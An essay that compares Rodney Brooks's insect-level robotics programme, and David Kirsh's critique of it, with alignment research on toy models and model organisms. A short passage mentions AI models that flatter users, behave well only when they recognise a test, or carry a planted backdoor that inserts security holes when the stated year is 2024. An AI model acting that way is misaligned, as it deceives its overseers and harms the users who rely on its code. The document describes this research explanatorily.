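# Insect-level robotics and its lessons for alignment research on simple model systems

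## Background: two research programmes that start with simple systems

Insect-level robotics was a research programme of the late 1980s and early 1990s. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and several others held that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers should first build complete robots that could move, sense and survive in an ordinary environment about as well as a simple insect, and only then attempt human-level intelligence. The robots changed robotics, but nobody progressed from them to human-level intelligence.

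Alignment research, a younger field, tries to make AI systems pursue the aims and respect the limits that their developers intend. Many people in the field worry most about systems more capable than any that now exist. They cannot experiment on those, so some of them study simpler ones, such as very small neural networks or language models in which they have planted a flaw. This work resembles Brooks's programme in strategy but not in technology. Brooks (1990) wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that his approach had nothing to do with neural networks, which now underlie nearly all of the best-known AI systems.

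### Classical AI and its robots

Around 1985 most AI researchers worked in a style now called classical or symbolic AI. A classical program holds symbols that stand for things in the world and applies explicit rules to them to work out what to do. In *When Philosophers Encounter Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes the most logic-based version as a library of stored facts with an "inference engine" attached. If such a system perceives that it is nearing the edge of a cliff, the engine retrieves facts about cliffs, gravity, impact, damage and brakes, and deduces that the system should stop, which it then does. Dennett notes that the hard part is completing the deduction before the system goes over the edge.

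A standard teaching example shows the method at its best. In the version in UT Austin's *Planning*, a set of course notes, a monkey in a cage wants some bananas that hang from the ceiling out of its reach, and the cage also contains a box. Ruiz (2019), in *Planning*, a class exercise adapted from a textbook, writes out what a planning program receives. The monkey is at place A, the bananas are at B and the box is at C. The monkey and the box are low and the bananas are high. The box is pushable and climbable. The goal is that the monkey has the bananas. The program also receives a list of possible actions, each with its conditions and its effects:

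| Action | What must be true first | What is true afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Go from x to y | The monkey is at x | The monkey is at y and no longer at x |
| Push an object from x to y | The monkey and the object are at x, and the object is pushable | Both are at y and neither is at x |
| Climb an object | The monkey and the object are in the same place, and the object is climbable | The monkey is on the object |

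One more action, grasping, requires the monkey to be at the same place and height as the thing it grasps.

From here the program can work backwards. To grasp the bananas, the monkey must be at B and high up. To be high up at B, it must climb something there, and the only climbable thing is the box, which is at C. So the monkey must push the box to B, and to do that it must first go to C. The plan is therefore to go to C, push the box to B, climb it and grasp the bananas. Ruiz also requires the monkey to end up low again, so the plan needs one more step, climbing down.

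Even this small problem takes some care, because ordinary logic only adds conclusions, and "the monkey is at A" becomes false when the monkey walks away. In Ruiz's version, each action deletes the facts it makes false. The UT Austin notes describe another solution, which labels every fact with the situation in which it holds, so "the monkey is at A in situation 0" stays true wherever the monkey goes next.

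All of this depends on a person having already described the scene as a monkey, some bananas, three places and a box strong enough to climb on. A different task might need a different description, and Brooks gave the example of a program that had to decide whether the bananas were rotten. A robot has to work out for itself, from camera or sonar readings, that "the box is at C".

The mobile robots of the period did this in a fixed order, which Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, named the sense-model-plan-act framework. The robot first sensed its surroundings and built a two- or three-dimensional model of the world from the readings. A planner then worked inside the model, where it could ignore the actual world, and produced a plan that included a path for the robot to follow. The robot acted only after the plan was ready. An earlier paper, Brooks (1986), *A Robust Layered Control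 System For A Mobile Robot*, divides the same process into sensing, mapping, planning, task execution and motor control. Brooks notes that the builder needs some version of every part before the robot can run, and that a later change to one part may force changes in the parts next to it.

Brooks's three examples were Shakey, which researchers at SRI in California built in the late 1960s, the Stanford Cart, and Hilare in Toulouse. All three used off-board computers so that they could run on the most powerful machines available. According to MIT Technology Review's *Rodney Brooks* (2019), Shakey had a wireless link to a mainframe and moved through rooms filled with large blocks. The Cart moved one metre every fifteen minutes, stopping after each short roll to take pictures and work out its next move. These robots spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model, and comparatively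 little on planning or acting.

Their makers had also prepared the surroundings, at least in part, and kept them nearly still. In some experiments with Shakey, a "gremlin" secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours. Around the Cart, only the angle of the sun changed, and the moving shadows confused the Cart's estimate of its own position and made it fail. Brooks thought researchers were assuming, at least implicitly, that they could solve the static case first and then go on to a changing world. He wrote that none of these early systems ever made that step. Brooks was not neutral, since he wanted to replace the whole approach, but the Cart's recorded speed supports his claim about slowness.

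### Behaviour-based robotics

Brooks's alternative came out of a month in Thailand in December 1984. He watched insects with brains of perhaps 100,000 neurons hunt, forage and dodge his hand, and concluded that they could not be doing the mathematics he required of his robots. Behaviour-based robotics, the approach that he and others developed, builds a robot from modules that each link sensing to action and produce a whole behaviour, without a central world model or planner. Allen, the first robot that Brooks built this way, had one module that kept it clear of obstacles, another that made it wander, and a third that sent it towards distant places. In his design, the subsumption architecture, such modules form layers that run in parallel, and newer layers can override the signals of older ones. The robot can operate in a limited way as soon as the first layer works. *The Attentional Spotlight*,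 a recollection by a former member of Brooks's later Cog project, gives the planned sequence of robots as insects, then an iguana, then a cat, and then possibly, if the cat went well, a human.

### Neural networks, language models and alignment

When Brooks began, classical AI already had a rival in connectionism. Connectionists hoped to get intelligence from large numbers of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells. In *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of Brooks's ideas, Jordanous (2020) describes connectionism as the other prominent school of the time and traces today's neural networks back to it.

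A neural network is a large calculation made of small identical steps, each carried out by a unit. A unit multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂, … by weights w₁, w₂, …, adds the results and a constant b, and passes the sum through a simple function f. Its output, f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), becomes an input to other units. The weights start out random, so the first results are useless. A training program then compares the network's output with the desired output, calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this many times, and the finished network follows rules that no programmer wrote.

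A language model is a neural network that learns in this way to predict text. Given the words "the monkey climbed onto the", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and by choosing one piece after another it can produce sentences, computer programs or plans. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Such a model can solve the monkey's problem from a plain English description. An engineer can read the classical planner's facts line by line, but nobody can read what a language model has learned about boxes that way, because it is spread over billions of weights.

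Alignment is difficult in large part because training favours outputs that score well, and quite different internal causes can lead to the same score. A model that learns from people's approval may learn to give accurate answers, or to agree with whoever is asking. On many questions, nobody could tell the two apart from the answers alone. The difference appears when the user is wrong, and in a more capable system that acts on its own over long periods, it could be harder to notice and more harmful.

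Governments are also concerned about such risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

A researcher whose main fear is a future system cannot examine that system yet. But if a model one day behaves well only when it recognises a test, developers will want methods for detecting this before they depend on the model. Such methods take years to develop, so the work has to start with systems that exist now.

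Frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, are the natural subjects for alignment research, and researchers do test them, but they are hard to experiment on. Training one costs far too much for anyone to make fifty copies that differ in a single ingredient. They are too large to analyse completely. The flaw a researcher wants to study may be rare in them, or may not have appeared yet. Researchers are therefore also interested in simpler stand-ins, and two kinds matter here.

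A toy model is a small network that researchers train on an artificial task to study one phenomenon completely. In one example, a network has to compress five made-up features into two internal numbers and then recover all five, which lets researchers see how it stores more features than it has internal numbers.

A model organism of misalignment is a language model that researchers deliberately train to have a particular flaw so that they can study the flaw. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, for instance, trained a model to write sound computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to slip in security holes when they gave it as 2024. The name comes from biology, where fruit flies and mice stand in for organisms that are harder to experiment on. (In "toy model" and "model organism" the word "model" means a stand-in. In "language model" it means the network itself.)

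### Simple creatures and simple worlds

The robotics debate centred on whether to simplify the agent or the environment. Researchers could build a limited agent and test it in the full environment, with all its noise and clutter, as they did with Allen in a busy laboratory. Or they could simplify the environment until even a sophisticated reasoner could cope with it, as they did with the monkey planner and, to a large extent, with Shakey among its blocks.

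Brooks wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that classical AI had demonstrated sophisticated reasoning in impoverished domains, and that its adherents hoped the ideas would carry over to richer ones. His own side had demonstrated unsophisticated tasks in noisy, complex domains and hoped the ideas would carry over to harder tasks. He conceded that both sides had only vague hopes that their ideas would generalize.

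Brooks recommended starting with the simple creature and called the simple world disastrous. In *A Mobile Robot Project*, Brooks (1985) had already insisted that his robot must operate in the world people inhabit, with no special environment. In the 1986 paper, he added that exact geometric solids may be useful models of a real room, but real rooms do not consist of them, and it is "a mistake to build a special world" in which the models are exactly right. The researchers who built such worlds knew they were artificial and expected to add the complications later, much as a physicist starts with a frictionless slope and adds friction once the simple case is clear.

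Alignment researchers also differ in what they simplify. Work on toy models simplifies both the network and its world. The researcher invents the data and so knows exactly what there is to find in it. That is the method's attraction, but it requires the kind of simplified world that Brooks refused to use. A model organism has a richer world, since it is a working language model that handles ordinary text, though it is often smaller than the frontier models of its day. To that extent it resembles Brooks's limited creature in a full environment. The resemblance is loose, because many of the tests take place in staged situations and researchers plant the flaw they study, which has no close counterpart in Allen.

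The lessons from the robots may therefore differ between the two kinds of alignment research. If Brooks was right about simplified worlds, his warning applies mainly to toy models. People who work with model organisms may be more concerned by what happened later in his own programme, where robots that coped with real rooms did not develop into anything like a human mind. Either lesson would bear on transfer, meaning whether a finding from one system holds in another. Brooks needed transfer from an insect to an iguana and eventually to a person, and alignment researchers need it from the networks they can take apart today to ones that nobody has built.

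## The case for building simple creatures first

Brooks made his fullest case for starting with insects in "Intelligence without representation", which he wrote in 1987 and published in 1991. He developed it further in "Elephants Don't Play Chess". Brooks wanted human-level intelligence as much as the classical researchers did, but he thought that people who went straight for it would build the wrong things and have no way of finding out.

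### Dividing intelligence into parts

AI researchers had divided up the work of building a mind because nobody could build one all at once. Some studied vision and others studied language, planning or the storage of knowledge, and they expected to combine the results eventually. Brooks thought human intelligence was too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to divide it correctly yet. He also thought that even with the right list of parts, researchers would not know what each part should pass to the next.

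The monkey planner, for example, requires statements such as "the box is at C", which its designers assumed vision researchers would eventually supply. Vision may not work by producing lists of named objects and their locations. If it doesn't, the planner will never get the input it requires, and experiments in which people type in the facts won't reveal the problem.

Brooks illustrated the danger with a story. Researchers into artificial flight in the 1890s travel by time machine to the 1980s and spend a few hours in the passenger cabin of a Boeing 747. They go home certain that flight is possible and start copying what they saw. They make good progress on seats and double-paned windows. They split into specialist groups because they heard that Boeing employs thousands of people, but the groups seldom talk to each other. The seat builders use solid steel because they assume that weight can't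 be a problem for such a heavy aircraft. All the researchers give up aerodynamics because none of the passengers they questioned knew anything about it.

The cabin corresponds to conscious thought. People can observe themselves planning a journey, and classical AI copied what they reported, but they can't observe how they keep their balance or pick out a cup on a cluttered table. The comparison holds only if reasoning is like the seats rather than the wings, which a classical researcher would dispute. Still, the story shows how a field could make steady progress on the parts it chose without getting closer to its goal.

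The essay then explains how such progress could pass for success. Brooks imagined a photograph of a hungry person sitting in a room with bananas just out of reach. A young child can look at it and suggest what to do. Planning programs received a written description instead of the photograph. As with the monkey, a researcher had already picked out what mattered, which left the program little to do but search through combinations of actions. Brooks held that this abstraction by the researcher was the hard part, and he called it "the essence of intelligence".

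His other example was MYCIN, a medical program expert at diagnosing bacterial infections. Brooks wrote that if a doctor reported that a patient had a ruptured aorta and was losing a pint of blood a minute, MYCIN would look for a bacterial cause. Its builders had decided what sort of problem it would face, and the program had no way to check whether a case fit that assumption.

Brooks had two answers to the defence that all scientists simplify and that vision researchers could fill in the missing stage later. The first was that each species has its own perceptual world, which depends on its senses. A robot that senses by sonar has one that no human shares, so reasoning that suits human descriptions may not suit the robot's input. The second was that those descriptions may not be right even for humans, because they come from introspection, which may only show how people describe things to each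 other. Most people never notice the large blind spot near the centre of their vision, so their account of how they see is poor evidence of how vision works.

Both answers show that a mismatch could occur, but not how large it would be. The classical researchers could repair a small mismatch when they combined the parts. Brooks expected a large one, partly because of how he interpreted the history of life.

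### What evolution spent its time on

In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks dated the first single-celled life to roughly 3.5 billion years ago and the first insects to 450 million years ago. On those figures, evolution took about 87 per cent of the history of life to produce an insect. Mammals came 200 million years after insects, humans in roughly their present form appeared 2.5 million years ago, and writing is less than 5,000 years old. Some of his dates are wrong (he put dinosaurs nearly 100 million years too early), but correcting them would hardly change the proportions.

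Rodney Brooks concluded that language, reasoning and expert knowledge must be fairly simple once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense enough of it to survive and reproduce. Evolution took longest to develop these abilities to move and sense, so they were probably the hard part. The roboticist Hans Moravec had already argued that mobility, acute vision and survival skills were a necessary basis for true intelligence.

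Brooks's title, "Elephants Don't Play Chess", also makes this point. He thought it unfair to dismiss elephants' intelligence because they can't play chess. Elephants have most of the abilities that took evolution so long to develop, such as perceiving and moving through a changing environment, and a chess program has none of them.

Brooks himself raised another reading of the same dates, that evolution may have sped up because it had arrived at symbols. If so, researchers could skip the slow part and start with symbols. He answered that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones, and that symbols without careful grounding would not match a robot's sensors and motors.

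Brooks's reply supports less than he needed. It shows which robots of the 1980s were better at crossing a room, but not whether those robots were any closer to language. Evolutionary time is also only a rough measure of difficulty, because life may have stayed single-celled for so long for reasons that had little to do with how hard it is to design a nervous system.

Brooks drew on everyday human behavior as well as evolution. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he credited the researchers Philip Agre and David Chapman with observing that most of what people do from day to day is routine activity, not problem-solving or planning. On that view, even a theory of human intelligence should begin with ordinary competence and treat puzzle-solving as a later addition.

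### Complete systems and ordinary rooms

If nobody knows the right way to divide up intelligence, researchers need a way to discover that they have chosen a wrong one. Brooks proposed building a complete creature at every stage and testing it in the real world. A complete robot has to turn sonar readings into wheel movements in time to avoid collisions, so a wrong interface between its parts shows up quickly. The same mistake can last for years when separate research groups build the parts and never connect their programs.

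*Fast, Cheap and Out of Control* (Brooks and Flynn, 1989) proposes exploring planets with swarms of small robots. One of its five principles is to insist on complete systems in the real world, so as not to "trick ourselves into skipping hard problems". The other four are to avoid planning in the traditional sense, to do without a central representation, to treat world models as impractical and unnecessary, and to take biology and evolution as guides.

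Working in stages also makes faults easier to find. When a builder adds a second layer of control to a first, a fault could lie in either layer or in how they interact. If the first layer has already run for long periods in ordinary surroundings, the builder can rule it out and needs to change only the second.

Brooks was less interested in tests that others devised. People who heard his talks often bet that some particular change to a robot's surroundings would make it fail. He called the habit of testing with ever more obscure cases "puzzlitis". He argued that handling a case that almost never occurs takes extra machinery, which can make a robot less reliable the rest of the time. This is sensible engineering advice, but it also lets the builder decide which failures count.

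Brooks called the general claim behind this method the physical grounding hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world. The system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typed input and output do not count.

Brooks was opposing the symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence consists of operations on symbols and that the symbols' meanings make no difference to the reasoning. If a programmer replaced the word "box" with "X17" throughout the monkey planner, it would produce the same plan, though a human reader would lose track of what the plan was about. In a robot that meets the physical grounding hypothesis, whatever takes the place of the word "box" has to be connected to actual boxes through cameras, sonars or touch.

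The hypothesis allows representations as long as they are grounded, but Brooks reported from experience that once builders accept grounding, they soon stop needing traditional symbolic representations at all, because a robot can look again instead of consulting a stored description. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense the right things often enough. This holds for a chair in front of the robot, but it is less convincing for a room the robot left an hour ago or for anything that has not happened yet, and critics soon raised this objection.

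The case against simplified test worlds is similar. Brooks imagined a robot whose builders test it among matte walls and square corners, with coloured blocks as the only obstacles. By accident, one module comes to depend on some of those properties, perhaps on every edge being straight. The modules that use its output then depend on them too, and the dependence spreads through the whole system. When the builders move the robot into an ordinary office, they gradually find that they have to rebuild every part and perhaps rethink the design. Brooks saw no such danger in starting with a simple creature, because evolution had done so successfully.

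Brooks developed his first robot partly in a simulator, but he built real-world errors into the simulation. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* describes simulated turns and movements that could be wrong by 5 per cent, and simulated sonar beams that could bounce off several walls before returning. He wrote that a less realistic simulation would lead to incorrect control programs.

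### Insects as whole animals

Randall Beer, a computer scientist at Case Western Reserve University, had a separate reason for studying insects. In *A Biological Perspective on Autonomous Agent Design*, Beer, Chiel and Sterling argued that people may not be the best examples to study yet, because they are too complex to model whole and scientists knew very little about the mechanisms behind human thought. Even when responding to a trivial surprise, a person may draw on a lifetime of knowledge and a great variety of skills.

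An insect is a complete animal of a more manageable size. It finds food, escapes predators, crosses uneven ground and switches between these activities as circumstances change. Biologists had begun to work out the neural circuits behind some of this behaviour. Beer and his colleagues did not consider such animals simple, and pointed out that even a millimetre-long worm with only 302 nerve cells can learn to associate one thing with another.

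The team built a simulated insect, loosely based on the American cockroach, and gave it an artificial nervous system of 78 model neurons and 156 connections. Each leg had its own circuit to produce a stepping rhythm. Neighbouring circuits inhibited each other, which discouraged adjacent legs from swinging at the same time. A single command neuron controlled the speed. As the neuron's activity rose, the gait changed, much as it does in real insects, from slow back-to-front waves of steps to a fast gait in which three legs swung together.

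Feeding worked in a similar way. The insect's sense of smell was always on, but the connections that turned it towards the smell of food were normally switched off. As its energy fell, a neuron that the energy sensor had been holding back became active and switched them on. In one run the hungry insect headed for food, hit a wall, followed its edge, lost contact with it and wandered out of range of the smell. It then met another wall, followed that until it picked up the smell again, and fed.

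The experimenters could test this nervous system more thoroughly than anyone could test a person's, because they could remove any part and watch the effect. When they cut all the connections from the command neuron to the six rhythm circuits, an insect that was already walking kept walking as before. An insect that started from rest with the same damage needed well over a dozen steps to coordinate its legs, while an intact insect usually needed only one. Beer and colleagues inferred that the command neuron normally sets the rhythm close to the right value, and that feedback from the legs can find that value on its own but takes longer.

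The project's makers also described its limits. Where they had no biological circuit to copy, as with wandering and following edges, they invented one. They had to tune many of the more than 500 parameters by trial and error. The insect could not learn, and it lived in a flat simulated world of immovable obstacles and circular patches of food, the kind of environment Brooks told people to avoid.

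Brooks was wary of copying animals closely. He warned in *Intelligence Without Reason* that evolution patches together whatever already works, so nervous systems probably contain leftovers that would only distract an engineer.

The two arguments for starting with insects can succeed or fail separately. Brooks's argument depended on insect-level robots eventually leading to human-level intelligence. Beer and his colleagues hoped to learn general principles of flexible behaviour, and they accepted that simpler animals could not directly explain many aspects of human behaviour. Their work would therefore keep much of its value even if it never led to human-level intelligence.

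### How the subsumption architecture works

Brooks designed the subsumption architecture so that a complete robot could run at every stage. Its basic component is the finite state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed number of states and changes state by fixed rules. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push from someone passing through locks it again.

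Brooks's machines could also store some values and run timers. Each could wait for a message or a timer, choose its next state by checking a condition, change a stored value, or calculate a result and send it out. In the 1986 paper, he reported that no module so far had needed more than sixteen states.

Fixed wires carry messages from an output of one machine to an input of another. The machines share no memory, so they have no other way to exchange information inside the robot. Each input keeps only the latest message, so a message is lost if another arrives before the machine reads it. Brooks noted that this happened quite often. It did little harm, because sensors kept producing fresh readings.

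A builder starts with a set of machines that gives the robot one complete ability, and tests it thoroughly. The next layer is a further set of machines, whose wires connect to those of the first. The new layer can read the old layer's messages, and it can interfere with them in two ways:

- Inhibition acts on an output. When a message arrives on the inhibiting wire, the machine's own messages cannot leave by that output for a short time.
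- Suppression acts on an input. It blocks the usual messages for a short time and puts the new layer's message in their place.

Suppose the old layer is sending "turn left" to the machine that steers the wheels, and the new layer suppresses that input and replaces it with "turn right". The steering machine receives "turn right" with no indication that it came from a different layer. The old layer keeps sending "turn left" because it receives no signal of the change.

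In the later version Brooks described in 1990, each inhibition or suppression lasted two clock ticks, and a tick was 0.04 seconds in most of the robots. A new layer therefore had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it failed or had nothing to send, the old layer regained control within about 0.08 seconds. In a classical robot, a failed planner would have left the wheels with no instructions.

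The old layer works without the new one, but the new layer taps the old one's wires, so its designer has to know the old wiring well enough to choose which wires to tap. The designer also decides in advance which layer takes priority in each conflict.

### Allen's three layers

Allen was about 43 centimetres across and 76 centimetres high, with a ring of twelve sonars spaced 30 degrees apart. A separate computer simulated the state machines and the wires between them, and exchanged data with the robot by radio.

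The first layer, which Brooks numbered zero, kept Allen from touching anything. It treated every sonar reading as the position of an obstacle that pushed the robot away, with a force that fell as the square of the distance. If sonar i points in direction uᵢ and measures a distance dᵢ, the total force is

F = −(u₁/d₁² + u₂/d₂² + … + u₁₂/d₁₂²)

where each u is an arrow of length 1 and the minus sign makes the force point away from the obstacles. If the total exceeded a threshold, the robot turned in that direction and rolled. A separate reflex stopped it whenever something was directly in front of it as it moved forward.

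Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that one obstacle is 1 metre ahead, another is 2 metres to the left, and everything else is too far away to matter. The first pushes backwards with strength 1/1² = 1. The second pushes to the right with strength 1/2² = 0.25. If we write each force as a forward part and a rightward part, the total is

(−1, 0) + (0, 0.25) = (−1, 0.25)

The total has a length of about 1.03 and points 166 degrees to the right of straight ahead, so the robot moves almost directly backwards.

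The second layer made Allen wander. Every ten seconds or so, one module chose a new random heading. Another module, called Avoid, read the total force from the first layer and added the heading to it. If the heading is straight ahead with strength 0.8, the sum is

(−1, 0.25) + (0.8, 0) = (−0.2, 0.25)

The sum has a length of 0.32 and points 129 degrees to the right of straight ahead. As long as its length exceeds the threshold, the robot moves mainly to the right and slightly back. The Avoid module sends this result to the steering module, where it suppresses the first layer's command to retreat. The robot can still avoid obstacles because Avoid has already included their force in the sum, and the stopping reflex works as before.

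The third layer sent Allen towards distant places. When the robot had been idle for a few seconds, this layer inhibited the wandering and looked for a corridor of free space. A module called Pathplan then stored the direction and distance of the chosen place and sent headings to Avoid, where they suppressed the random ones. Avoid could still change each heading to steer around obstacles, so the robot did not always go where Pathplan sent it. Pathplan therefore received a running total of the robot's actual movements, measured at the wheels, and used it to correct the next heading.

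The example can continue for several moves if we assume that the chosen place is far away and straight ahead, Pathplan keeps sending a heading of 0.8 in that direction, and the robot rolls a distance in metres equal to the length of the sum before it recalculates.

| Move | Robot's position before the move | Sum of forces and heading (forward, right) | Direction of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At the start | (−0.20, 0.25) | 129° to the right |
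| 2 | 0.20 m back, 0.25 m right | (0.13, 0.33) | 68° to the right |
| 3 | 0.07 m back, 0.58 m right | (0.20, 0.47) | 67° to the right |
| 4 | 0.13 m forward, 1.05 m right | (0.46, 0.52) | 48° to the right |
| 5 | 0.60 m forward, 1.58 m right | (0.72, 0.44) | 32° to the right |

After the fifth move the robot is 1.3 metres forward of its starting point and has passed the obstacle. At each move, the program only repeats the same addition from a slightly different place. Anyone watching would say that the robot backed off, decided to go round on the right and then resumed its journey, but the program contains no such decision, no plan for a detour and no module for getting past the obstacle.

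With only its first layer running, the real Allen seemed to prefer open areas. It found a large empty space and stayed there until someone approached. It stopped because the forces were too weak or too evenly balanced to move it, and no module stored such a preference. Two people walking together could herd it through doorways or between rows of disk drives.

Brooks and Flynn wrote that different parts of a robot could "believe" wildly inconsistent things, but that these beliefs existed only in the observer's mind. Brooks also took from Herbert Simon, a founder of classical AI, the idea that complex behaviour may simply reflect a complex environment.

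Pathplan stored the direction and distance to Allen's destination, but not its detours. Brooks later complained that critics had misread him as rejecting every kind of representation. In a passage that Jordanous quotes, he wrote that he had rejected traditional representation schemes and explicit goals, but that a robot could contain partial models of the world. Allen's sonar module produced such a model, a small map of the obstacles around the robot. But the direction and distance in Pathplan seem to have been an explicit goal, although a very modest one.

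The design coped with some errors that nobody had programmed it to recognise. A faulty sonar reading sometimes led Allen to choose a destination on the far side of a wall. The robot approached until the pull of the destination and the push of the wall almost cancelled out, then stopped. The third layer detected only that the robot was idle, so it looked for a new corridor, and Allen set off again.

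According to the 1986 paper, Allen ran by itself for several hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though the people who served as moving obstacles were careful to move slowly. The third layer was also unfinished. Brooks had planned to find corridors with a pair of cameras, but that program was not ready, so the physical robot used its sonars. In the simulated runs, a special module supplied exact descriptions of two corridors, which meant that a person had again done the abstracting.

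### What Brooks promised

In the 1987 essay, Brooks judged that his robots were already closer to a simple insect than to a bacterium. He set a target of "simple insect level intelligence within two years" and added that this goal was worth nothing if his group did not deliver it. He gave no date for human-level intelligence. He noted that evolution took 3 billion years to get from single cells to insects and only another 500 million to reach humans, but said he meant this to show how hard insects were, not to predict his own progress.

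Brooks presented his view of the later stages as a belief. He thought that layers for mobility, vision and survival were necessary for intelligence of the human kind, and that there was at least a plausible path from his robots to more intelligent machines. The essay did not claim that adding layers would be enough to eventually produce a person. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* was bolder. In it, Brooks wrote that his side believed it had, in principle, found the foundation of intelligence, and he asked for the same freedom to work step by step that classical researchers enjoyed.

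He had sketched the path as early as 1986, as a series of eight levels that each included the ones below:

| Level | What the robot can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Avoid contact with objects |
| 1 | Wander without hitting things |
| 2 | Explore by heading for distant places that look reachable |
| 3 | Build a map and plan routes |
| 4 | Notice changes in its surroundings |
| 5 | Reason about identifiable objects and perform tasks with them |
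| 6 | Make and carry out plans that change the world |
| 7 | Reason about how objects behave and adjust its plans |

Brooks's robot Allen had reached levels 0 and 1 and part of level 2. The top three levels cover much of what classical AI had attempted from the start, and the monkey-and-bananas problem belongs at level 6. Brooks expected to return to these tasks after building the lower levels, but he had not shown that layers of the same kind could handle them.

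In his 1987 essay, Brooks asked how many layers a builder can add before their interactions become too complex, how sophisticated behaviour can become without central representations, and whether fixed networks of simple machines can learn. He wrote that only experiments could answer such doubts. In 1990 he compared the hope that useful behaviour would emerge from interacting modules to classical AI's reliance on rules of thumb, and conceded that neither was guaranteed to work. He also listed as an urgent problem how to make more than about a dozen behaviour modules work together productively.

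## The case that insect robots would not lead to human-level intelligence

Brooks thought only experiments could show how far his approach could go, but critics found reasons for doubt early in the experiments. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), David Kirsh, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied to Brooks's "Intelligence without representation" in the same journal volume. He took Brooks to be claiming that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts and runs on control mechanisms that people share with insects. Kirsh thought the true figure was much lower, though he admitted that it depends on how one counts abilities.

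### What Kirsh accepted

Kirsh agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, and his main example was a jigsaw puzzle. A correctly placed piece stays correct whatever the player does next, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. The player also doesn't have to work out the whole shape of every piece, because a corner or a curve is often enough information. A player who can't decide between five pieces can push one into the gap and see where it fails to fit. Kirsh called such puzzles perceptually hard but intellectually simple.

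Robots can use similar shortcuts. In a building where all the doorways have square corners, a robot may find them by looking only for a top right corner and a bottom left corner, suitably arranged. This works as long as the robot stays upright and the doorways stay the same shape. Finding a reliable cue for each task is hard work for the designer, but Kirsh thought that dividing behaviour into tasks, as Brooks did, made it possible.

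He called this behaviour situation-determined, meaning that the agent can tell what it should do next from what it can perceive now. This requires that the agent can perceive enough cues from where it is, and that a move that looks good now won't cause irreversible trouble later. Jigsaws meet both conditions, but chess fails the second because taking a piece can lose the game ten moves later.

### What Kirsh meant by a concept

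For Kirsh, a creature has a concept if it can find what is common to a range of situations, treat that as something in its own right, and combine it with other concepts. Someone who has the concept of red understands that apples and paint can both be red, and can wonder whether some other object might be red. Someone who can judge that 5 is a prime number can also judge that it comes after 4. A robot module that moves the hand whenever it detects a streak of red can't apply redness to anything else, so it doesn't have the concept of red in Kirsh's sense.

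Concepts also allow a creature to respond to things it can't perceive. A child who knows that dogs feel pain may decide not to hit a dog, even though it is showing no pain. Kirsh was certain that chimpanzees have concepts and praying mantises don't. Dogs may have the beginnings of them, and human babies acquire them soon after birth.

Kirsh usually treated concepts as symbols that a system can combine according to rules. But he accepted that a system might have the same abilities without containing symbols an observer could identify. This matters for language models because nobody can read their contents directly, as they can with a classical planner.

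### Activities that present cues cannot settle

Kirsh listed five kinds of activity in which an agent needs more than it can currently perceive:

- Dealing with other agents often requires predicting what they will do.
- Preparing for what is out of sight includes taking precautions against a danger that has not yet appeared.
- Taking an objective viewpoint is necessary for following a new recipe, using advice or adapting a strategy from another situation. The person giving the advice may see things from a different position, so the listener has to translate it.
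- Problem solving includes working out how many sheets of paper will wrap a package, or rearranging a refrigerator to make room for a new pot.
- Creative activity, such as conversation, music or mime, is not a response to any particular stimulus.

Making tea for guests involves several of these. Something like Allen's layers could control the pouring and stirring, but first the host has to know how many people are coming and make sure there are enough cups, saucers, biscuits, tea and water. When loading the tray, the host has to consider how many things are still to go on it, how well they will stack, and how stable the pile must be to survive the walk to the parlour. The host can't see any of this by looking at the half-loaded tray. Kirsh concluded that people spend most of their lives making choices that their immediate surroundings narrow down but do not settle.

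As Kirsh understood him, Brooks would answer that consulting an organised memory takes too long for most actions. Kirsh pointed out that speakers choose among dozens of words within a fraction of a second, and that the choice must involve concepts of some sort. If people can use concepts that quickly in speech, they may be able to do so in other activities. Kirsh admitted that how people do this was a complete mystery, so the example shows that brains can use concepts quickly but gives engineers no method for building a robot that does.

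Kirsh also disagreed with Brooks about how much of life is routine. He wrote that he often drove home on autopilot, but at some point he had to choose between Torrey Pines Boulevard and the highway, and he did so by thinking about what would happen on each. The figure of 97 per cent can't settle much, because the share of life that is routine depends on whether one counts minutes or decisions. Measured in minutes, the drive was nearly all routine, which supports Brooks, but counting decisions gives more weight to the one that determined the route.

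### Why success with insects is weak evidence about people

By the time Kirsh wrote, Brooks's robots could wander, avoid obstacles and follow corridors. In these tasks, local cues are usually enough and mistakes are easy to recover from, since a robot that rolls into a corner can roll out again. Success at them therefore gives little reason to expect success at tasks without these advantages, where Kirsh expected several difficulties.

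A robot that takes a wrong turn must recognise places it has passed to retrace its path. But a place can look quite different from the other direction. Many animals can tell by scent whether they have been somewhere before. People rely mostly on sight, so they need a record of a place that does not depend on where they stood when they saw it.

Another difficulty was transferring a skill to new objects. A robot might pick up drinks cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny round surface, but those cues won't help it pick up a coffee cup. The designer can add another layer for cups, and perhaps another for flyswatters, until the system becomes so complicated that somebody redesigns it around what the tasks have in common. That person has then done the abstraction for the robot, which is what Brooks had accused classical researchers of doing for their planners.

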